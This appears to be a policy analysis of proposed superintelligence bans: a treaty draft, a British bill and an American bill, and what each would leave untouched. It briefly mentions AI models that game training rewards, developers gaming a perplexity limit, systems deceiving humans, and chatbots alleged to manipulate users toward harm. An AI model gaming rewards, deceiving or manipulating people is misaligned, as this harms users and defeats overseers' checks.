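Another weakness of training thresholds is that developers can improve a model's results without training it further. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they use more computation on each one, for example by working through several approaches and checking the answers. This computation happens during inference, so it doesn't count towards a limit on training.

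The treaty's inspectors would be badly placed to stop a dangerous use of an existing model. One of their simplest tools relies on chips needing to exchange data much faster in training than in inference. A data centre with only slow connections between its chips can run existing models but cannot train large new ones. Slow connections therefore don't prevent harm from inference.

Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, controls would have to cover inference and would be more invasive.

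That condition may already hold. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR did not measure how quickly training gets cheaper, but if that had sped up to the same degree, to ninefold a year, the 3.6 years would shrink to about 1.8.

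It also undermines the idea of tracking a few thousand experts, because anyone with enough chips and a copy of a model that can lead research can use it to do a skilled researcher's work. An agreement signed today would probably need rules on inference from the start, which the 2025 draft was designed to do without.

### The British bill's resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's draft does not rely on a compute threshold, which better algorithms could make less effective. It treats computing power as a "precursor resource", which the government must monitor but need not cap. Designated major suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much computing power each customer gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the Act.

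"Precursor skills" are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. ControlAI lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering the training data and making sure that training does not reward the behaviour.

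Developers would also have to manage other abilities likely to carry over into a listed skill. This is sensible in principle, because a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking. But programming is one of the main things AI companies sell, and the bill leaves the Home Secretary to decide how much of that improvement developers must prevent.

The remaining category, "precursor accelerants", covers research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The bill names only one such goal, automated AI research.

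These categories help determine whether a developer has committed the main offence, which covers reckless as well as intentional work towards superintelligence. Once a court has presumed a substantial risk because a precursor skill improved, it would ask whether the developer ignored that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Failing to take the required precautions is normally enough to establish recklessness if the failure is connected to the risk.

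A developer can cite extra precautions, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence from arising. Years of planning how to control a superintelligence safely would not count at this stage, though a judge could consider that work at sentencing.

Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. Intentional work on automated AI research carries the same penalties, even if no superintelligence results. Neglecting the precautions is a separate offence punishable only by a fine, which the government would set later. The clause on that fine cites the wrong subsection, so as drafted the fine may not apply to anybody, though Parliament could easily correct that.

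#### Would Anthropic's research be illegal in Britain?

The bill covers only activities in the United Kingdom. Anthropic's August research would have been illegal under it if the company had done the research in London and had been intentionally pursuing the goal of having AI carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy".

Claude has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Claude could hardly lead research without influencing the methods, so the case would depend on what human supervision involved. The company would be within the law if a researcher approved each plan before Claude carried it out, but probably not if the researcher gave Claude a goal on Monday and read the results on Friday.

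The bill does not define "a substantial extent". A court might well accept that August's 26% qualified and that February's figure of less than 1% did not. But the offence lies in pursuing the goal, so prosecutors could argue that a company deliberately working towards the August figure in February had already committed it. Anthropic used its own models' ratings to produce the estimate, and what it counts as leading research may not match the bill's test. A prosecutor would learn more from records of who approved what, and when.

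The bill's test for automated research also has a loophole. For precursor skills, the bill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the research test has no such wording. A company might try to comply by paying somebody to approve hundreds of Claude's plans a day without reading them properly. A judge might refuse to call that approval, but the drafters could have settled the point by including the same wording in both tests.

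### The American pause and list of traits

The pause in the bill by Sanders and Casar would start immediately, and its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the treaty's upper limit. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell threefold a year, then in about a year and a half a developer could stay under the bill's threshold and still match a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. The pause is supposed to last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules, which could easily take longer than that.

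The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which apply regardless of the amount of computation. Reason reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers and, according to Roll Call, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including for use only inside the company.

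Claude would fare much worse under this list than under the British bill. The British offence depends on how a company conducts its research, and a company can avoid it by having people approve the plans. The American test is whether the system can automate research, regardless of how closely people supervise it. A system that led a quarter of a leading laboratory's research would very probably meet that test. Anthropic could then be breaking the law by possessing Claude, even if it stopped using Claude for research.

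Casar may settle for a narrower bill. In November 2026 Casar said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Its drafters would have to choose between restricting conduct, as in the British approach, and banning the capacity, as in the American one. When asked how the skinny bill would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill.

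### Are the precursor rules too broad?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would ban AI already in use, relying mainly on the sponsors' own words. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Deceiving humans, another listed trait, could cover even more systems, since a poker program that bluffs arguably does it.

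Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI doesn't settle what would happen to the leading models. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar gives a better answer, which is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the dangerous capability. But a developer would struggle to remove a model's ability to do AI research while keeping it good at programming and mathematics, which make up most of AI research.

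The sponsors could also openly defend the bill's breadth. They cited these abilities as reasons for the bill, so they may well intend to ban systems that have them. That position is coherent, and anyone who thinks AI-led research is the last step before superintelligence should probably hold it. But it makes the bill's title misleading, because voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the bill would also ban the best AI now on sale.

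The British bill requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament evidence that they restrict no more than necessary. These safeguards do not apply to the main offence. Section 7 states that "activities designed to facilitate" superintelligence include any designed to materially improve a precursor skill.

The precursor skills include acquiring money, which covers the ability to generate revenue independently in amounts large enough to buy services or hire staff. Read literally, the bill would impose a life sentence on a start-up's founders for setting out to build a much better AI agent for running an online shop, and it expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to do good. Prosecutors would surely not bring that case. The drafters could still remove the problem by leaving improvements in skills to the rules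 on precautions, where the penalty is a fine, and keeping life imprisonment for people who are trying to build superintelligence or disregard an obvious risk of it.

Scher and colleagues mostly accept this criticism. They say their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers. They also expect the research restrictions to be fairly broad within AI, but hope the damage outside it will be negligible. They argue that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and that losing some useful models is much less bad than human extinction. How persuasive this is depends on how likely extinction seems. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance would justify the treaty, but someone who puts it at one in a million will mostly see the lost models and restricted research.

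### Limiting a model's score instead of its training

In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, both of whom these rules would bind, proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But their plan would let companies pass every limit with good enough safeguards, so it is closer to licensing than to a ban.

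They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time.

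Perplexity has an advantage over training compute. If a company learns to train the same model with a third of the computation, the model falls below a compute threshold, but its perplexity stays the same. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well before they start training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose lead author was Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, found that errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as computation increases.

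Kaplan nevertheless thinks perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan gave Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Cheating would take little ingenuity. A developer could adjust a model to spread its probabilities more evenly, which would worsen its perplexity without changing its most likely next word. The model would look weaker but answer most questions just as well. An inspector with full access to the model could probably catch that trick, but others would be harder to spot.

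The concern about reinforcement learning is more serious. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. It can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company close to its perplexity limit would have a strong reason to do more of it. Scher and colleagues observe that the resulting reasoning models are especially prone to finding unintended ways to earn the reward, which means that a limit intended to improve safety could end up encouraging training that teaches models to cheat.

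Companies could add tests of hacking, research and other practical skills to the perplexity limit. These tests would cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict their results before training, so the treaty draft counts operations instead.

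## What would a ban leave untouched?

The British bill and the treaty draft would leave most of today's AI legal. The American bill would too, except for the strongest models. Nearly every system that police forces, employers, lenders and welfare offices use on people could stay in service, so a ban would do little about surveillance or unfair automated decisions. It would do somewhat more about the environmental harm from data centres, though they use most of their electricity for work that the drafts permit.

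### AI that would stay legal

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty meant to stop AI from improving while letting people keep the AI they already have. Under the draft, a hospital could keep running a model it had already downloaded for as long as its computers lasted. It could also build new products around the model, because the draft's controls on training methods do not cover techniques that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as writing better prompts.

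A cloud company could run the same model for millions of customers, but only in a declared data centre where inspectors can check that the chips are not training anything new. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant checks inside the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer visits.

The British bill does not restrict the use of existing models unless they amount to superintelligence, with one exception. Section 29 of ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary order a company to restrict a system already in use if one of its precursor skills, such as hacking, had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The company would not need to have broken any law. Each order could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it indefinitely by reviewing it and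 giving Parliament reasons each time. Ignoring an order could mean two years in prison.

Specialised systems are not guaranteed an exemption. The treaty's technical body may authorise carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and anything else its director considers safe, but it has no duty to do so, and either the United States or China could veto a carve-out. A carve-out can allow a supervised training run above the limit of 10²⁴ operations, or make approval the default for a smaller run.

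Some scientific models would need that permission. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train (Hayes et al., *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, 2025), which is 7% over the treaty's limit. Biologists could keep using ESM3 but would need permission to train a successor of the same size. Governments might hesitate to grant it, because a tool for designing medicines could also help somebody design a toxin.

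Self-driving cars would be legal in Britain, since they do not threaten the army or the police. AI that designs cars is a less clear case, because the bill lists developing dangerous technology as a precursor skill and includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car. In the United States, the pause would apply to a driving system only if its training took 10²⁵ operations or more, and the separate list of banned traits would apply only if the system could do something like deceive people or modify its own functions.

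### Work abroad and work by governments

Under section 38 of the British bill, an activity is covered only if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. If staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters designed a model and supervised its training in an American data centre, the bill would probably apply. It would not apply if a team in California did everything. It is less clear what would happen if a London executive approved the Californian team's budget. The court may consider funding decisions, but a single budget approval is hardly a substantial part of the work.

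A company could therefore comply by moving its researchers abroad, and a superintelligence built there could threaten Britain just as much. ControlAI proposes to address this through diplomacy, by requiring the government to seek a treaty and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on superintelligence at least once every six months.

The treaty draft is harsher toward countries that refuse to join. It would let only member states own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so other countries would lose access to those chips even for ordinary purposes. Sanders and Casar would apply a milder form of the same pressure by backing up diplomacy with export controls.

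The drafts also differ on whether they bind governments. The treaty binds them directly because states are its parties. The British bill expressly binds the Crown in Part 2, which bans superintelligence, and in Part 3, which restricts precursors. The express wording matters because British statutes normally bind the state only if they say so or clearly imply it. For this reason, the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the ban on smoking in public places did not apply in state prisons.

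Part 4 of ControlAI's draft, which contains the penalties, inspections and emergency orders, lacks the clause binding the Crown. On a strict reading, the Ministry of Defence would have to obey the ban, but inspectors could not insist on entering its laboratories. A judge might decide that Part 4 must bind the Crown too, because the ban would otherwise be hard to enforce against the government. Adding one sentence to the draft could settle whether Part 4 binds the Crown.

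As the American sponsors summarize it, the ban would bar any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, which leaves doubt about whether it would cover the Pentagon. American courts presume that "person" does not include the government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), though "entity" might include it.

Even a government that could not build superintelligence would remain free to use ordinary AI on its own citizens.

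### Surveillance

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and officers may stop anyone whose numbers are close enough to those of someone on it. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces this way in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025). The force made 962 arrests as a result and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The error rate was very low, but the police still checked the identities of millions of people they had no reason to suspect. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

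American immigration officers carry a similar tool on their phones, an app called Mobile Fortify. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported that it searches about 200 million images. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

Data fusion joins records that different agencies collected for different purposes, so one search can return a person's address, car and benefits. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that immigration officials were to get access to personal data on the 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Twenty states sued to stop the transfer. In April that year, the immigration agency ICE had hired Palantir, a data-analysis company, for about $30 million to build a system for selecting people to deport and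 tracking their departures.

Employers monitor people too. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. It found that 90% of American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Much of this is ordinary software, such as programs that assign shifts or log how fast people work.

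None of this depends on anyone building superintelligence, and face recognition needs too little computing power for any compute threshold to affect it. A widely used design performs about 24 billion operations to process a photograph, and about three times as many to train on it. Training it with 20 passes through 42 million photographs takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of what the treaty would allow without approval. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, could finish the training in about two hours.

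A deeper limitation of the British definition is that Section 3 protects the police and other state authorities from AI but does not address how they use it on citizens. A system that let the police follow every resident of London would make the police stronger, so improving it would make it less like a superintelligence as the bill defines one. The list of precursor skills does not include identifying or tracking people, and the American sponsors' summary does not mention surveillance.

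Sections 12 and 37 allow British officials to use the information they collect only to carry out or enforce the Act. This sensibly protects the customers of large computing suppliers, whose names and purchases would go on a register. But an inspector who came across an illegal database of faces in a data centre could not report it to the privacy regulator.

A ban would also need some surveillance of its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the treaty's measures, which include centralising AI chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. Inspectors could see training data containing health records and bank details, though the draft requires logs of who looked at sensitive data and forbids inspectors to remove it. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is much more dangerous, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.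 They suggest multilateral oversight, narrow powers and openness as safeguards.

That reply will convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming will see the treaty as a sure loss of privacy in exchange for protection from an imaginary danger. The British bill does better on this point because its limit on the use of information is the kind of narrow power that Scher and colleagues recommend.

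A ban could still prevent some surveillance that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues include mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the risks from more advanced AI. Police forces already hold far more video than their officers can watch, and a capable enough model could analyze all of it and describe what it shows. Existing models can do part of that work, so a ban would slow this kind of surveillance without stopping it. It would not affect the face-recognition vans or the deportation database.

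### Automated decisions about people

Much of the software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan calculates scores from past records. If the records reflect old discrimination, the scores usually will too, even when the software isn't given an applicant's race. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about its lending model. The model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and the attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

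The numbers in hiring are much larger. Derek Mobley, an American job-seeker, claims that screening tools made by the software company Workday discriminate against older applicants, among others. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday, which denies the claim, told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers. That figure gives a sense of how many people such tools might affect, but it can't be used to count those wronged by them because it includes rejections by human recruiters.

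Police forces use software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, based on past crime records. Officers then spend more time in the places it flags and record more crime there, so the new data seems to confirm the forecast. Amnesty International UK found in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used such tools.

#### Australia's Robodebt scheme

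Robodebt, a welfare scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019, is among the best-documented cases of harm from automated decisions. The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual totals. The software therefore divided each person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

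Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, lost the job, and then spent six months on unemployment benefit, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign A$1,000 to each fortnight of the year, including the 13 without work. Under the rules then, that was close to the income at which a single person's benefit stopped, so the government would demand back nearly everything it had paid.

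Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. Automation raised the number to as many as 20,000 a week. People who received a letter had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and many simply paid.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a recipient, was unlawful, because an annual average does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known,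 and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two compensation payments come to roughly A$1,350 for each person the government had pursued, before legal costs.

All three drafts would allow Robodebt. It would not count as AI under the British bill, because its developers specified in advance everything the software did. The treaty would limit training runs, and Robodebt had none. The victims won using ordinary social security law and a claim for the return of their money. Other laws deal more directly with automated decisions.

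A ban would also miss most decision systems that do use machine learning, because lenders and recruiters can train them with very little computation. At least the treaty would not stop a company from repairing a biased model. Adjusting a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (fragment of text) in the new training material. Adjusting a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, far below the level that needs approval.

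#### Chatbots that manipulate people

The British bill does cover one harm from AI now in use. Several American families sued chatbot companies in 2024 and 2025, alleging that the chatbots had contributed to suicides. The bill's precautions on precursor skills would apply to manipulation, which ControlAI defines to include causing psychological harm such as psychotic conditions and "sustained social isolation".

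The protection is partial. The duty applies to improving the skill, so a company could keep selling an already manipulative chatbot as long as it did not become more manipulative. The Home Secretary could order the company to restrict the chatbot only if the skill threatened national security, and one person's death would not meet that test. The definition also excludes manipulation that leads only to opinions or expression protected by human rights law. Propaganda that changed millions of votes might therefore be excluded, but a campaign that persuaded people to attack a power station would be covered.

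### Electricity, water and air pollution

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published the most widely used figures in *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and would use about 945 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. Generating their electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. Data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water a year, including water used by the power stations that supplied them. That is about forty days of England's public water supply.

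These figures include email, video and everything else that runs in a data centre. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher who studies the energy use of computing, estimated in *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (2025) that AI accounted for up to a fifth of data-centre electricity at the end of 2024 and could approach half by the end of 2025.

A ban on training would affect only part of AI's energy use. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) reports that inference took about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. *Sustainable AI* (Wu et al., 2022) reports that Meta devoted 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) estimated inference's share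 across the industry at 80% to 90%.

The split can be very different at a company that mainly builds new models. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research spending went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

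If AI uses half of all data-centre electricity and training takes 10% to 40% of that, stopping all training would save 5% to 20% of data-centre electricity. On the IEA's forecast for 2030, that is 47 to 189 terawatt-hours. Even with the larger saving, data centres would use about 756 terawatt-hours, 82% more than in 2024.

The true saving could be smaller, since none of the drafts bans all training and a company with idle chips would have good reason to rent them out for inference. It could also be larger, because companies are building many of the biggest sites partly to train future models, and a credible ban might persuade investors to cancel some of them. Nobody has good data on how many. A ban would probably slow the growth of these costs but not reverse it.

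Local pollution does not follow the global average. Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines to power the Memphis data centre where it trains its Grok models. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the turbines, counted 35 of them in the spring of 2025 and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. The turbines had no air permits. xAI argued that temporary equipment did not need permits, and in July the county gave it one for 15 turbines. A ban on large training runs would remove the site's original purpose, but the neighbours would gain little if xAI used the same chips and turbines to answer customers' questions.

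The treaty could make matters worse for some neighbourhoods by moving chips into fewer, larger sites. Scher and colleagues considered the danger of putting such sites near cities, but they were concerned with damage from a forced shutdown rather than generator fumes. They chose not to forbid it, partly because data centres are often near cities already.

The treaty's restrictions on research would also have an environmental downside, because more efficient chips and algorithms reduce the electricity needed for each answer. Under the treaty, a popular model might still be running on today's chips ten years from now. But greater efficiency often leads people to use a technology more, so the restrictions' net effect on electricity use is uncertain.

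ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) notes that Americans grew more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the previous year. Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention this impact, although Sanders' separate bill to halt data centre construction is directly relevant to it.

Britain's Home Secretary could use ControlAI's draft bill to collect better figures on electricity. The bill treats computing power as a "precursor resource" and lets the minister add others that are measurable and essential to building a superintelligence. Electricity meets both criteria. If it were added, large suppliers would have to report how much they provided to each major customer, but environmental regulators would gain nothing because the same limit on sharing information would apply.

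### Jobs and the concentration of power

Supporters of a ban argue that it would also help with problems it does not target. Scher and colleagues think a halt would be effective against the misuse of powerful systems and mass unemployment caused by AI, so people who do not fear losing control of AI might support it too. They suggest that world leaders could keep the halt in place until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power.

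A ban could plausibly protect jobs in the future, since a company cannot replace its accountants with a model that nobody may build. But employers are still working out what existing models can do, and a ban would not stop them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Some economists blame higher interest rates for part of the decline. Any part that AI caused came from models that the treaty, and probably the British bill, would leave in use. The American bill might protect more jobs if its list of banned traits took the strongest models off the market.

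The announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. If superintelligence would give its owner unmatched economic and military power, preventing it would also prevent that concentration of power. This would be a very large benefit that rules about surveillance or hiring could not provide.

A ban could entrench the power of today's leading AI companies. They would keep the models they had already trained, while a newcomer could not legally train a rival of the same size. Models that anyone can download would limit the incumbents' advantage, but the treaty would stop anyone from substantially improving them. Sanders seems to recognise that a ban does not redistribute wealth. In June 2026, according to ABC News, he introduced a separate bill for a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time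 tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

### What each draft would allow

In this table, "legal" means only that the draft itself would not forbid the activity. The column for the American bill relies on the sponsors' summary and press reports.

| Activity | Treaty draft | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a published model that already exists | Legal | Legal, unless it is a superintelligence or the Home Secretary restricts it in an emergency | Legal only if it is not a superintelligence and has no banned trait |
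| Training a face-recognition system | Legal without approval | Legal | Legal |
| Training a successor to ESM3 of the same size | Illegal without a carve-out | Legal, unless it improves a precursor skill | Legal, unless it has a banned trait |
| Running a self-driving car | Legal | Legal | Legal, unless it has a banned trait |
| Scanning faces in the street | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Calculating welfare debts by averaging | Legal | Legal | Legal |
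| Running a large data centre for inference | Legal under monitoring | Legal, but designated suppliers must register customers | Legal for permitted models |
| Building superintelligence wholly abroad | Illegal in member states; other countries lose access to chips | Legal | Unclear; the government would seek treaties and use export controls |
| A government building superintelligence | Illegal | Illegal | Probably illegal, but the wording leaves doubt |

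## Do calls for a ban distract from present harms?

A ban on superintelligence would leave face-recognition vans, hiring software and most data centres running. Some critics go further and argue that campaigning against superintelligence makes governments less likely to act on those systems. Evidence could support or undermine this claim, but there is little so far. Nearly all of it concerns talk of human extinction rather than calls for a ban, because the bills for an outright ban reached Parliament and Congress only in September 2026.

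### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from several of them, it has four premises:

1. Lawmakers, funders and the public have limited time, money and attention for AI.
2. Superintelligence takes a large share of these.
3. Without it, much of that share would go to present harms.
4. AI companies gain from the shift and encourage it.

The first three claims would be enough to show that calls for a ban distract from present harms. The claim about companies adds a motive and gives people a reason to distrust anyone who warns about superintelligence.

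O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that every moment spent debating how to control AGI that does not exist "is a moment not spent addressing algorithmic harms affecting millions today". O'Sullivan sees the same imbalance in government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its firmest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks.

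Müller and Spielkamp make the complaint about money in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They say outsized resources go to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today, and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has directed to AI safety research.

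In the 2023 Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender claimed that speculative dangers draw regulators' attention away from present harms. They accused AI companies of publishing research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while the technology contributed to wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination.

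The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the industry gains from talk of AGI, which it calls "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who played down AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On that reasoning, AGI has a better chance of solving the problem, so the world should build more data centres. The institute thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect as promises about AI, because both make the technology look all-powerful, which attracts investment and strengthens the case for racing China.

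This last premise supports a much stronger objection to the companies' own warnings than to a ban. An executive who says that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that a responsible company must therefore build it first, is making a sales pitch. A bill that could jail that executive and dissolve the company is hard to call a sales pitch. Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermists worry about risks that don't threaten current business models, but the American bill might take the best models off the market.

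O'Sullivan may be closer to the ban's supporters than the essay's tone suggests. The essay mainly objects that companies present AGI as inevitable so that people stop asking whether anyone should build it. Sanders and ControlAI are asking that question. O'Sullivan also suggests international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI research and a rule requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment.

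The AI Now Institute is still partly right. Campaigners for a ban have to persuade people that superintelligence is possible and perhaps near, and they can't control how investors or generals act on that belief. At the United Nations, Trump used the same belief to argue for winning the race rather than for a ban.

### Two other complaints

People often confuse the charge that a ban distracts from present harms with the complaint that it doesn't cover them. That complaint is mostly correct, but a ban can leave a harm uncovered without making it worse, just as a law against drink-driving doesn't cover burglary but doesn't cause it either.

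The other is that superintelligence is imaginary. Hanna and Bender say this in the same breath as they complain of distraction, and so does El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which calls existential risk an "ideological distraction" largely because nobody had observed AI improving itself without human direction. (An existential risk, in this debate, usually means a risk of human extinction.)

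Any of these complaints can be true without the others. If superintelligence is impossible, a campaign against it might still waste only the campaigners' time. If it is possible and near, the campaign might be worthwhile even if it draws attention away from efforts to address face recognition.

The strength of this objection depends a good deal on how near superintelligence is. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gave a mild version of the argument from limited resources. It accepted that the risk was real but advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems. It argued that progress seemed to be slowing and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Just over a year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about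 a quarter of the company's research and development. The same reasoning now supports different priorities than it did in July 2025.

Müller and Spielkamp's deeper objection is to the arithmetic behind longtermist priorities. Suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, and some policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. A longtermist who multiplies the two would credit the policy with saving 10 billion lives, more than are alive today, so no hospital or privacy law could match it. They add that the probabilities come from expert opinion and, unlike the odds of a coin toss, can't be checked by repeated trials.

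These are good reasons not to decide the question by multiplication alone. But the case for a ban doesn't depend on counting future generations. At the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider enough to justify their treaty, the expected loss is about 800 million people who are alive today, and at 1% it is about 80 million. A critic can reply that the true probability is far lower, but that claim about how real the danger is would need its own evidence.

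A 2023 editorial in Nature called on people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, defends the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle explains why someone should work on superintelligence, but not how many people should.

### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

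The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, but recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so these were not random samples of either country.

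Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for all three reading groups.

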